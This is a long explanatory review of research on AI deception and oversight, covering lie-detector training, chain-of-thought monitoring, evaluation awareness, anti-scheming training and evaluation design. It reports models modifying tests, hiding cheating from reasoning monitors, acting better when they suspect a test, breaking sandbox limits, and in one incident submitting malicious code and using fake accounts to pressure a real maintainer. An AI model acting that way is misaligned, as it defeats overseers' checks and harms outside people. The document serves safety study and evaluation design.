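Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a user's question about them, a true answer and a deceptive answer. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable material to children because a filter failed, and the company's finance chief asks the app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened. The true answer describes the failure, and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts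 as deceptive only if it directly contradicts the background facts, so nobody has to work out what a model believes.

Cundy and Gleave's experiment imitates a company with cheap reviewers, who prefer a lie when they don't notice it, and expensive reviewers, who notice every lie but can't read everything. A lie detector decides which answers the expensive reviewers read. It is a simple statistical classifier that takes as input the activations of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, which are the numbers inside the network as it processes an answer. Cundy and Gleave trained the detector on 5 per cent of the examples and ran it on the rest. The reward was 2 for a lie the detector missed, 1 for a true answer and −1 for a caught lie.

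A formula stood in for human reviewers, using the rewards to choose the preferred answer in each pair, so that an undetected lie beat the truth 73 per cent of the time. By the same formula, a caught lie should win 12 per cent of the time, although the paper gives 5. The detector's only role in the training was to determine which lies counted as caught. It always read the activations of the original model rather than those of the model being trained, so a model could evade it only by wording its answers differently.

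### Learning by trial and learning from examples

Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods. In one, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each question (eight in this study), and a separate "reward model" scores them. The researchers had trained the reward model on the labelled pairs to predict which answers reviewers prefer. GRPO compares each score with the group's average and adjusts the model's weights to make answers that score above average more likely. The adjusted model then writes the next answers, so a successful kind of lie can emerge during training, become common and be refined.

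Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on fixed pairs of answers, adjusting its weights so that the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The model writes no answers of its own during training.

GPT-4o judged how many of each trained model's answers to new questions were lies, and its verdicts agreed with people's in 91 per cent of cases. The original Llama model had lied in 22 per cent of its answers. With GRPO, the models lied in over 85 per cent of answers when the detector's true positive rate was below about 75 per cent. The threshold is nearer 60 per cent in an appendix on the same set-up, so its exact position is uncertain. With DPO, lying stayed under 25 per cent at realistic detection rates.

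### When lying pays

Suppose a model lies without regard to the detector, which catches a share $t$ of all lies. Its average reward for a lie is

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t.$$

A truthful answer gets a reward of 1, so lying at random gives a higher average reward, $2-3t$, only when $t$ is below one third. The table compares this average with what three of the trained models did.

| Training method | Share of lies the detector catches | Average reward for lying at random | Answers that were lies after training |
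|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |

Lying at random would have earned less than the truth in all three cases, and −0.1 at a detection rate of 70 per cent. A model that lies in nine answers out of ten under such a detector must have learned to tell lies that the detector tends to miss. If the detector catches a share $c$ of the lies a model actually tells, lying earns more than the truth when $c$ is below one third, however large $t$ is. The same distinction separates open from concealed types in the three-type model, though there a caught type left no copies.

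The calculation is approximate because GRPO maximises the reward model's score, not the rewards themselves. The reward model has to use examples to learn which lies the detector misses, and it makes mistakes.

Those mistakes help explain why a strict detector led to honesty. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2 at every detection rate, so, as Cundy and Gleave point out, lying undetected was always the policy with the highest reward. But with roughly 60,000 lies in the data, a detector that catches 95 per cent leaves only 3,000 undetected examples, while one that catches 57 per cent leaves nearly 26,000. With few examples, the reward model can't learn well what an undetected lie looks like. When the researchers gave the reward model more informative labels, the detector had to catch more lies before GRPO produced an honest model.

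So the detection rate mattered, as the three-type model predicts, but apparently because it limited the supply of hidden variants. It did not make hiding unprofitable. More capable models may need fewer examples to learn to hide, so the honest result is less secure for them. But detectors also became more accurate as the models they read grew larger. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend with size among models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, though all three became mostly honest when the detector caught over 90 per cent of lies.

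The reward model's mistakes probably aren't the whole explanation. When the detection rate fell from 88 to 70 per cent, the share of undetected lies that a version of the reward model recognised rose from 35 to 55 per cent, but lying still jumped from about 25 to about 90 per cent. This is likely partly because GRPO keeps strengthening whatever scores best. Once the best lie so far scores even slightly above the truth, training can continue until nearly every answer is a lie.

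The DPO model was trained on the same labelled pairs, so it also had examples of undetected lies. But it could not try new lies and see how they scored, and one pair per question gave it little evidence of which features got a lie past the detector. It seems to have learned mainly how often the lie was the preferred answer. At a detection rate of 82 per cent, the formula makes the lie the preferred answer in about 23 per cent of pairs, and the DPO model lied in 15 per cent of its answers. Developers can't simply switch to DPO, because it usually produces less capable models than GRPO does.

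### Lies that only just pass

Many of the undetected lies had suspicion scores well above those of true answers and just below the detector's threshold. A lower threshold would still have caught them, but it would also have raised more false alarms. Training stopped lowering these lies' scores once they fell below the threshold, as the threshold rule for mimics predicts.

False alarms may encourage lying. In a version of the scheme where nobody reviewed the flagged answers, a true answer that the detector flagged by mistake also earned −1. Lying became less common as the detection rate rose towards 90 per cent, but more common above that, where false alarms were frequent. False alarms also help concealed types in the three-type model, because they penalise clean ones. Cundy and Gleave suggest another cause, that false alarms give the reward model extra information about the detector. The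 result is preliminary, and one unusually deceptive model contributed to it.

If reviewers checked answers at random, the model could not find a kind of lie that reliably avoids review. In the main experiment, a detector that catches 80 per cent of lies sends the expensive reviewers about 45 per cent of all answers, including those they labelled to train it. If they read the same number at random, the average reward for lying would be $2 - 3 \times 0.455$, or about 0.64, which is less than the reward for telling the truth. The detector is useful when lies are rare, because random checks would then have to cover many honest answers to catch the same number of lies.

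### The penalty for drifting from an honest model

GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the model that training started with. The quantity it maximises is

$$J = R - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $R$ is the reward, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_0$ the starting model. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how differently the two models distribute probability over possible answers, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is called KL regularisation.

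A short calculation shows how it can prevent concealment. Suppose the starting model gives a certain kind of undetected lie with probability $p$, and training makes the model give only lies of that kind. The divergence is then $\ln(1/p)$. An undetected lie earns 1 more than the truth, so, if the starting model nearly always tells the truth, the change pays only when

$$\beta \ln\frac{1}{p} < 1, \quad\text{or}\quad p > e^{-1/\beta}.$$

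The starting model would have to give such lies at least once in about 22,000 answers at $\beta = 0.1$, the experiment's usual setting, and at least once in about 150 at $\beta = 0.2$. The penalty therefore discourages hiding, most strongly for the disguises the starting model uses least often.

The experimental results point in the same direction. With a detector that caught 68 per cent of lies, lying fell towards zero as Cundy and Gleave raised $\beta$. When they set $\beta$ below 0.05, about 90 per cent of answers were undetected lies. With a detector that caught 91 per cent, $\beta$ mattered much less. At the lowest values of $\beta$, the undetected lies became so formulaic that a human reader would have noticed something wrong.

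The protection depends on the starting model being honest, because the KL penalty preserves whatever that model does. Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models are using weaker and weaker KL penalties. All the results come from one dataset with simulated reviewers, so the conditions should carry over to other settings better than the exact percentages.

### Penalising a model's written reasoning

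Many language models write out their reasoning before they act or answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is useful to a monitor, often a second language model. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor a more advanced OpenAI model during its training. The model being trained had found two ways to pass programming tasks without doing the work. GPT-4o detected 60 per cent of these cases when it was given only the model's actions and final output, and 95 per cent when it was also given the reasoning.

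In a separate experiment with a less advanced model, the researchers then made the monitor part of the reward. The model had to repair a small program so that all its tests passed. The instructions forbade changing the tests, but nothing prevented the model from doing so. To measure cheating independently of the monitor, the researchers undid any changes to the tests and ran them again. If the program now failed, the model had cheated.

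Without a penalty, the model cheated increasingly often during training, and its reasoning openly mentioned the plan. Halfway through, the monitor caught nearly every case. In the penalised run, the model earned its reward only if the tests passed and the monitor found nothing suspicious in the reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), the penalised model solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than the unpenalised one, but it concealed almost all of its remaining cheating from the monitor.

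In this experiment the monitor could see the model's reasoning but not its actions. The researchers withheld the actions to isolate what the penalty did to the reasoning. The cheating was hidden from this monitor, but a changed test would have been obvious to anyone who looked at the edits.

Even so, the comparison with the lie detector suggests that a high detection rate for open cases offers little protection when a model can easily drop the sign being detected. Training against a detector that caught 95 per cent of lies produced a mostly honest model, but a monitor that caught nearly all open cheating did not prevent concealment. The likely reason is that the sign the lie detector used was more closely tied to the behaviour. The detector examined the answer that contained the lie, so any disguise still had to be a lie. The monitor examined a separate text, and a model can change a test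 without first writing that it will.

Early in training, the penalty had only benefits. About a quarter of the way through, cheating that the monitor missed began to rise quickly. A developer who could measure cheating independently of the monitor could stop training then, but no such measurement exists for most real tasks.

Baker and colleagues also tried discarding flagged attempts instead of training on the monitor's verdicts. They let each model attempt a task up to 32 times and kept the first attempt that the monitor accepted. Midway through training, the monitor often rejected all 32 of the unpenalised model's attempts. The developer would then have no usable answer, but would know that something was wrong. The penalised model could always produce an attempt that passed.

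Milder selection pressure is harder to rule out. While training its advanced model, OpenAI repaired the faulty tasks that the monitor helped to find. Baker and colleagues recognise that this puts a slight "evolutionary pressure" on the reasoning, because cheating that the monitor misses is still rewarded, but they had found no evidence of an effect. OpenAI advised developers not to apply strong pressure to written reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites four further studies, the latest from 2026, in which training against a monitor made reasoning less informative.

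### Reasoning that nobody penalised

To find out when a model's reasoning stops being informative, researchers need to measure how informative it is. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict some property of a model's behaviour. Their score multiplies the monitor's true positive rate by the share of harmless cases it correctly leaves unflagged, so a monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25. One of their 13 evaluations uses programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. A model whose code passes the tests must therefore have cheated, and the monitor should be able to tell from the reasoning. The group released most of the datasets in April 2026, as described in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026).

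They also trained two models to be hard to monitor, to see whether the tests would detect it. Rewarding one model for generally uninformative reasoning lowered its score sharply, at first mostly because it wrote much less. Penalising the other for mentioning three particular topics, including cheating on its reward, lowered its score on only one of the 13 tests. Those topics rarely came up in training, so there was little to penalise. The group did not do a broad series of runs and draws no strong conclusion.

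Ordinary reinforcement learning, with no penalty on the reasoning, looked harmless in comparison. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitorability rose early in two large training runs and did not fall substantially afterwards. Monitorability was generally higher when models reasoned longer.

Yan and Hewitt found an exception when they trained three models on rewards that contradicted the instructions. In one task, for example, the prompt set a word limit, but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. In another, the model had to compare two answers that people liked equally, and it received a higher reward for preferring the one from Google's Gemini. The training did not use a monitor. After training, the models followed the flawed reward in 87 per cent of answers on average, compared with 5 per cent for models trained on the correct reward. Yet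 a monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18 per cent of these cases. In the word-limit task, a model could reason about staying within the limit and then write three times as much.

No detector was used in this training, so selection against one can't explain the result. The reasoning followed the instructions in the prompt, while the reward changed the answers directly. Exceeding a word limit takes no planning, so the behaviour may never have needed to show in the written reasoning. The rewards in OpenAI's large runs presumably rarely contradicted the prompt so directly, which may be why those runs looked better. Uninformative reasoning is therefore not proof to a developer that a monitor put pressure on the model during training.

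Yan and Hewitt restored much of the missing information by having a language model infer from examples what the reward favoured, then putting that description in the prompt during training. The flawed reward stayed in place, but the models' reasoning mentioned it far more often, and monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

### How much a model can leave unwritten

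Written reasoning is reliable evidence about a model only as long as the model needs it and can't easily shape it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tests the second condition. Researchers asked 13 models to follow an instruction about their reasoning while solving a problem, such as to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters. The models complied in 0.1 to 15.4 per cent of cases. Larger models complied somewhat more often, but compliance fell with longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning. In one small model, it fell more than tenfold during training.

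Following an instruction about spelling is only a stand-in for hiding a plan. More importantly, selection can produce concealment in a model that can't follow such instructions. Nobody told the penalised model in Baker and colleagues' experiment to hide anything, but training still changed its reasoning. OpenAI accepts that models with little control over their reasoning could still become hard to monitor if developers put pressure on that reasoning.

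Newer models also have more control over their written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report by 凤凰网科技, says that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. It also says that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes.

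That increase affects whether a model can cheat without revealing it in its written reasoning. Baker and colleagues had expected complicated cheating to be harder to hide than a simple change to a test, because a model might have to reason about it in writing. The more a model can do without writing out its reasoning, the fewer kinds of cheating will be hard to hide for this reason.

Developers can also put pressure on reasoning by accident. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had urged them to consider how their decisions affect it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts that a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of the reasoning to the reward during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long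 time. Anthropic therefore can't assume that nothing in training selected for harmless-looking reasoning. The exposure doesn't prove that these models learned to hide anything, since its effect depends on what the reward favoured.

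## AI models that recognise safety tests

A model can hide a behaviour without disguising its outputs if it recognises tests and behaves well in them. The organisms in Ofria's experiment stopped replicating when they received the test's fixed numbers. A language model has more possible clues that it is being tested, such as an implausible company, a password left in plain view or a task that happens to end in a moral dilemma.

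Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognises every test hides nothing if it would have behaved just as well without recognising them. Researchers therefore need to know both how often a model recognises tests and whether recognising them changes its behaviour. Most published figures cover only how often models recognise tests.

### Four measures of recognition

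The most common way to check whether a model recognises safety tests is to search its written reasoning for remarks that the situation may be a test. This needs no extra experiment, but it misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down. If the number of remarks falls, the model may be recognising fewer tests or only mentioning them less.

Researchers can also ask a model what it thinks a task is for. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 simulated hacking challenges that were really tests of alignment, or whether a model keeps to what people intend. The model mentioned this possibility in its reasoning in 2 per cent of runs. When the researchers asked afterwards what the challenge was for, 45 per cent of its answers mentioned testing alignment. The question may have prompted some of those answers,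 so 45 per cent can't be taken as the share of runs in which the model recognised the purpose while working.

A third method is to have a model sort a mixture of transcripts from tests and real use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 correctly identified alignment tests from their transcripts, and often their precise purpose. Including real use gives a false positive rate, without which a model that called everything a test would get a perfect score. But sorting measures only whether a model can recognise tests from finished transcripts. The same model may never consider whether it is being tested while it is doing a task.

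The fourth method is to look for signs of recognition in the model's activations. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts, one telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in activations between the paired prompts to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it. In each of six openly available models, at the best layer, a random test prompt scored as more test-like than a random real one over 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The real prompts came from users' conversations and the test prompts from a set of honesty questions, so differences in subject and style may account for part of the result.

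The internal measure hardly agreed with what the models wrote in their answers. A judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers, and prompts with test-like scores were hardly more likely than others to lead to a remark about tests. In four of the six models, the peak correlation between the two measures was lower than for a random direction. There is still some connection, because pushing the activations towards the test side could make a model mention tests more often.

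A model can also show internal signs of recognising a test without mentioning it. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's tools indicated that Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts but didn't write this down. Even two counts of how often models mention being tested can conflict. The review *Claude Opus 4.8* describes one that rose from earlier models to Opus 4.8 and another that fell.

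### From recognition to behaviour

A short formula shows what these measures leave out. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share $s_T$ of test cases and a share $s_U$ of cases in ordinary use. It misbehaves in a share $m$ of cases when it suspects nothing and in a share $m'$ when it suspects a test. If the cases are otherwise alike, the test understates misbehaviour in ordinary use by

$$(s_T-s_U)(m-m').$$

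As an invented example, say a model believes it is being tested in 80 per cent of test cases ($s_T$) and 5 per cent of ordinary ones ($s_U$). If it misbehaves 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't believe this ($m$) and 2 per cent when it does ($m'$), it misbehaves in 3.6 per cent of test cases and 9.6 per cent of ordinary ones. If $m$ and $m'$ are equal, the test is accurate however often the model recognises it. Counting the model's remarks about being tested gives a rough value for $s_T$, and sorting transcripts helps researchers estimate $s_U$. To find $m-m'$, they have to change what the model believes about a task without changing the task.

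OpenAI's researchers tested how information about an evaluation affects agents on long tasks that contain a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) report that telling an agent it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured did make a significant difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted its success rate in opposite directions.

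They also compared six models' decisions in tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often named the wrong objective. An agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may ignore a warning that it would heed in real use. Ferrara's defeat device conceals behaviour by making the test result better than the reality. Here the test result is worse than the reality, which is still a reason to doubt the test.

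### The anti-scheming study

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They wanted to stop models from taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They gave OpenAI's reasoning model o3 written principles against such behaviour and trained it to reason about them before acting. In tests that differed from the training tasks, covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent, but the share of cases in which o3 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent.

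The researchers tested whether awareness had caused some of the drop by pushing the models' reasoning towards treating the same situation as a test or as real. Covert actions became rarer when a model treated the situation as a test and more common when it didn't. So $m$ was larger than $m'$, and the researchers could not rule out that awareness explained part of the drop.

o3 wrote that it suspected a test in only 4.5 per cent of cases, too few to explain most of the 12.6-point drop in covert actions. Even if every one of those cases would otherwise have ended in a covert action, they would account for only 4.5 points. If o3 had still acted covertly as often as before training when it suspected nothing, and never when it suspected a test, it would have had to suspect a test in about 97 per cent of cases, nearly always without writing so.

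Removal of the behaviour therefore seems to explain most of the improvement better than concealment does, though concealment may account for some of the rest. But the measure counts only recognition that models put into words, so it can't rule out that they often recognise tests without saying so. Readings of the models' internal activity in the same cases could rule this out, as could a count of covert actions in real use.

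### A by-product of capability

The study also found that spoken awareness rose more in a training run that had no safety training. Training against covert actions can't have caused the rise in that run, which suggests that awareness came with greater capability. A model that gets better at working out what a task requires may also get better at noticing that the task is artificial.

Heidari and colleagues found support for this earlier in training. In successive versions of the Olmo model family, the internal difference between test and real prompts was already present in the base models, which had only learned to predict text. It became clearer after the first round of training on example answers and changed little afterwards. Ferrara suggests that models learn from text what an evaluation looks like, which would explain why the difference appears so early.

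However, training for capability is also a form of selection, because a model that recognises what is being scored gets higher marks. The run without safety training therefore shows that awareness can rise without selection by safety tests, but other kinds of tests may still have selected for it.

Even if the ability to recognise tests began as a by-product, it could become useful for concealment once developers choose models by their test results, just as malaria parasites' earlier loss of HRP3 became useful once clinics relied on rapid tests. Researchers could look for this by tracking $m-m'$ through training. If selection by safety tests is leading models to use this ability, the difference should grow more when developers penalise failures on those tests than in a matching run where they don't.

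### Recognition that goes unmentioned

A model that rarely remarks on being tested may still recognise tests, as further analysis of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 suggested. The model made such remarks less often than Opus 4.5, according to its system card, the developer's published report on the model's tests. But analysis inside and outside Anthropic suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. The blogger Mowshowitz quotes this passage of the system card in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

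Here the model recognised the test without saying so. Anthropic judged that this awareness was not distorting the test results much, and Mowshowitz agreed for now. Unspoken recognition alone isn't evidence that bad behaviour was either eliminated or concealed, because it concerns $s_T$ and not $m-m'$. If the model behaved worse when its internal signal of a test was suppressed, that would be evidence of concealment.

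Mowshowitz predicted that later Opus models would recognise tests better and mention them less. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), looks more broadly at how people might lose the ability to audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. It draws on 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government, charities and universities. Because the report is a forecast of how oversight may weaken, it can't show whether any particular model conceals a behaviour. Two months later, AISI had to investigate an incident of its own.

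### The attack on a real maintainer

UK AISI challenged Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, and that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

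Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They returned to the point just before the model submitted the code and edited the summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 statements that the maintainer was real or had nothing to do with the exercise. A simulator without internet access then supplied the results of the model's actions. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

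The model attacked in full view of its evaluators, so the behaviour had been neither eliminated nor concealed from the test. In AISI's wider set of challenges, the model seldom suspected a test of alignment. It did often conclude that its target was simulated. A model that thinks nothing is real may see no harm in an attack, while one that thinks someone is checking its conduct generally holds back. Because the two suspicions have different effects, a single percentage for "awareness" that combines them is hard to interpret.

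The model often gave bad reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. It cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep. Sometimes it also cited the clock showing 2026, which was the correct year. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured going ahead. They suspect that training rewarded reasoning that reached whatever conclusion let the model continue the task.

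If so, selection produced something that works like concealment from a monitor, even though the model wasn't avoiding a test. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would see an attack described as a legitimate exercise. For this reason, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a similar incident. The evidence about training is indirect. The replays were also simulated, so a model that doubted they were real was correct. Comparing versions of the model from successive points in training would show whether the one-sided arguments increased as it earned more reward for finishing tasks.

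### Better behaviour alongside more suspicion

AISI then built 100 simulated challenges to test other models. Each began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason when it did not proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
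| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero in the table. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have attacked. Opus 5.5, by contrast, mostly gave the reasons one would want for not attacking. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

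Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected an alignment test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

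If a model never attacked when it suspected a test, it would have to be suspicious in 99.5 per cent of runs for awareness alone to reduce attacks from 60 to 0.3 per cent. Opus 5.5 made no delivery in 300 runs, including any in which it wrote nothing about an alignment test. This suggests that selection at least partly removed the behaviour, unless the model also suspected a test in nearly all the runs where it did not mention one. The evidence would be convincing if the model also held back when neither its reasoning nor its internal readings showed suspicion.

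Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, raises the same difficulty. That month, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reported on tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a model. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5 and 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5. It also voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models did, though Mowshowitz had expected such remarks to become rarer. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which a pre-release version considered, in 96 per cent of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

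If a model broke the sandbox's limits in 39 per cent of cases when it didn't suspect a test, and never when it did, it would need to suspect a test in 92 per cent of cases to bring the overall rate down to 3.1 per cent. A suspicion rate of 96 per cent would be enough, but that figure comes from a different set of tests, and considering that a situation might be a test is weaker than believing that it is. Opus 5.5 also did about as well in the sandbox while voicing less suspicion, which suggests that suspicion isn't the whole explanation.

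Anthropic has an internal measure that tries to capture whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. An investigator examines the model's activations, and a judge model scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts met this standard, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, the system card doesn't give the direction or size of the effect. The affected choice might be a refusal to misbehave, or only a decision to double-check an answer.

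In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a small experiment that measured how much a model's cheating changed when it was told about the test. The experiment used a honeypot, a test that offers an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, cheated in 34 per cent of runs. This fell to 7 per cent after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent.

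On peralice's wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, and peralice judged that it lied, overclaimed and exploited weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 did. One would expect concealment to produce good behaviour in recognisable tests and little change elsewhere, and this is the clearest sign of it in the recent Claude models. However, the evidence comes from a few days' work, which tested the added line on one honeypot and used one ordinary task for comparison.

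The added line may have reduced cheating because the model was unsure whether the shortcut was allowed and took the mention of its behaviour as a hint that it wasn't. Researchers could check this with a prompt that forbids the shortcut without mentioning a test. If cheating fell just as far, the original line might only have clarified the rules. Concealment would be the better explanation if the model kept cheating until it was told its behaviour was being measured.

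## Designing evaluations that do not select for concealment

A test selects for concealment when hiding a behaviour is an easier way to pass than giving it up. Developers can change which is easier through what they measure, how often they feed the results back into training, and what they do when a model fails. Some precautions conflict. For instance, keeping a test secret makes it harder for a model to learn, but also harder for outsiders to check.

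### Held-out tests and retries

Suppose a model with a concealed fault passes a release test 30 per cent of the time. Whenever a version fails, the team trains another and tries again. If it tries up to five independent versions, and all of them have the fault, the chance that one passes is

$$1-0.7^5 \approx 0.83.$$

| Versions the team is willing to try | Chance that a faulty one passes |
|---|---|
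| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 97% |

None of these versions has learned anything about the test. To bring the chance that at least one faulty version passes in five tries back down to 30 per cent, the test would have to pass only about 7 per cent of faulty versions, and a test that strict would usually fail more clean ones too. Real versions aren't independent. If they share the same data, they may all fail for the same reason, which would make the true figure lower than 83 per cent. If the team trains each version on the failures of the last, the chance of passing probably rises with every attempt, which would make the true figure higher.

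A team can therefore log each time someone uses a test's results to train a model or choose between models, and retire the test after a fixed number of uses. It also needs at least one strictly held-out test, whose scores nobody may act on, to check the other tests. If a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of cases on the release test and 9 per cent on a comparable held-out one, the release test is probably no longer reliable. The team should then hold back the model as well, and log that decision as one use of the held-out test.

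Baker and colleagues' experiment with written reasoning shows why a separate measure is useful. Rerunning the original program tests exposed cheating that the monitor used in training had missed.

Good tests are expensive to write, and a held-out test can't be used to improve the model. It can also leak. Ferrara points out that the field works to raise scores on published benchmarks and promotes the models that do best, which has much the same effect as rewarding a model in training. Developers can look for leaks by planting distinctive strings in the test files and checking whether a model has learned them, or by searching the training data for paraphrases of the questions. These checks can find copied or paraphrased questions, but they can't detect a model's general familiarity with what safety tests look like.

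### Volkswagen and measurement in real use

Laboratories test a car's emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that let the wheels turn while the car stays still. Software can detect the test from patterns such as the lack of steering and the fixed timetable the car follows. Volkswagen's software did this and adjusted the engine to emit less nitrogen oxide than on the road.

In a 2014 study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road and documented how they differed from laboratory results. According to Ferrara, this finding led to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation in 2015, and regulators then began comparing laboratory and road results and treating the gap as the quantity that matters.

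The road measurements could reveal the gap even if nobody knew what the software detected, or that the software existed. A stricter limit in the roller test would not have revealed the gap, because the software would still have detected the rollers. The last fix in Ofria's Avida experiment worked for the same reason as the road measurements, since it measured replication in the population itself.

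For an AI model, the equivalent is to sample decisions from ordinary use and score them by the same standard as the test. Hsu and Arnesen define the gap as the difference between a model's performance on an evaluation and its performance on real decisions that depend on a comparable distinction. OpenAI has begun to track this gap. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

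The comparison should also include several earlier versions. If each version misbehaves 10 per cent more often than the one before, the tenth successor misbehaves about 2.6 times as often as the original, although no comparison between consecutive versions looks alarming.

Checking behaviour in real use may find a fault only after it has done harm. Volkswagen's cars were already polluting the air when the West Virginia researchers measured them. A developer can limit the damage by releasing a model to a few users at first, but detecting rare faults takes large samples. To be 95 per cent confident that a fault occurs in fewer than one case in 10,000, reviewers would have to examine about 30,000 random cases and find none. They would also be reading users' private work. Outsiders would find such checks harder than the West Virginia researchers did, because anyone can measure a car's emissions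 on the road, but usually only the developer can see what a model does for its other users.

A deeper objection is that real use can become a test too. If developers retrain on whatever the monitor flags in deployment, they select for misbehaviour that the monitor misses. It would help to have people review a random sample of interactions in full, whether or not the monitor flagged them, and to keep those reviews out of training.

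### Consequences as well as signs

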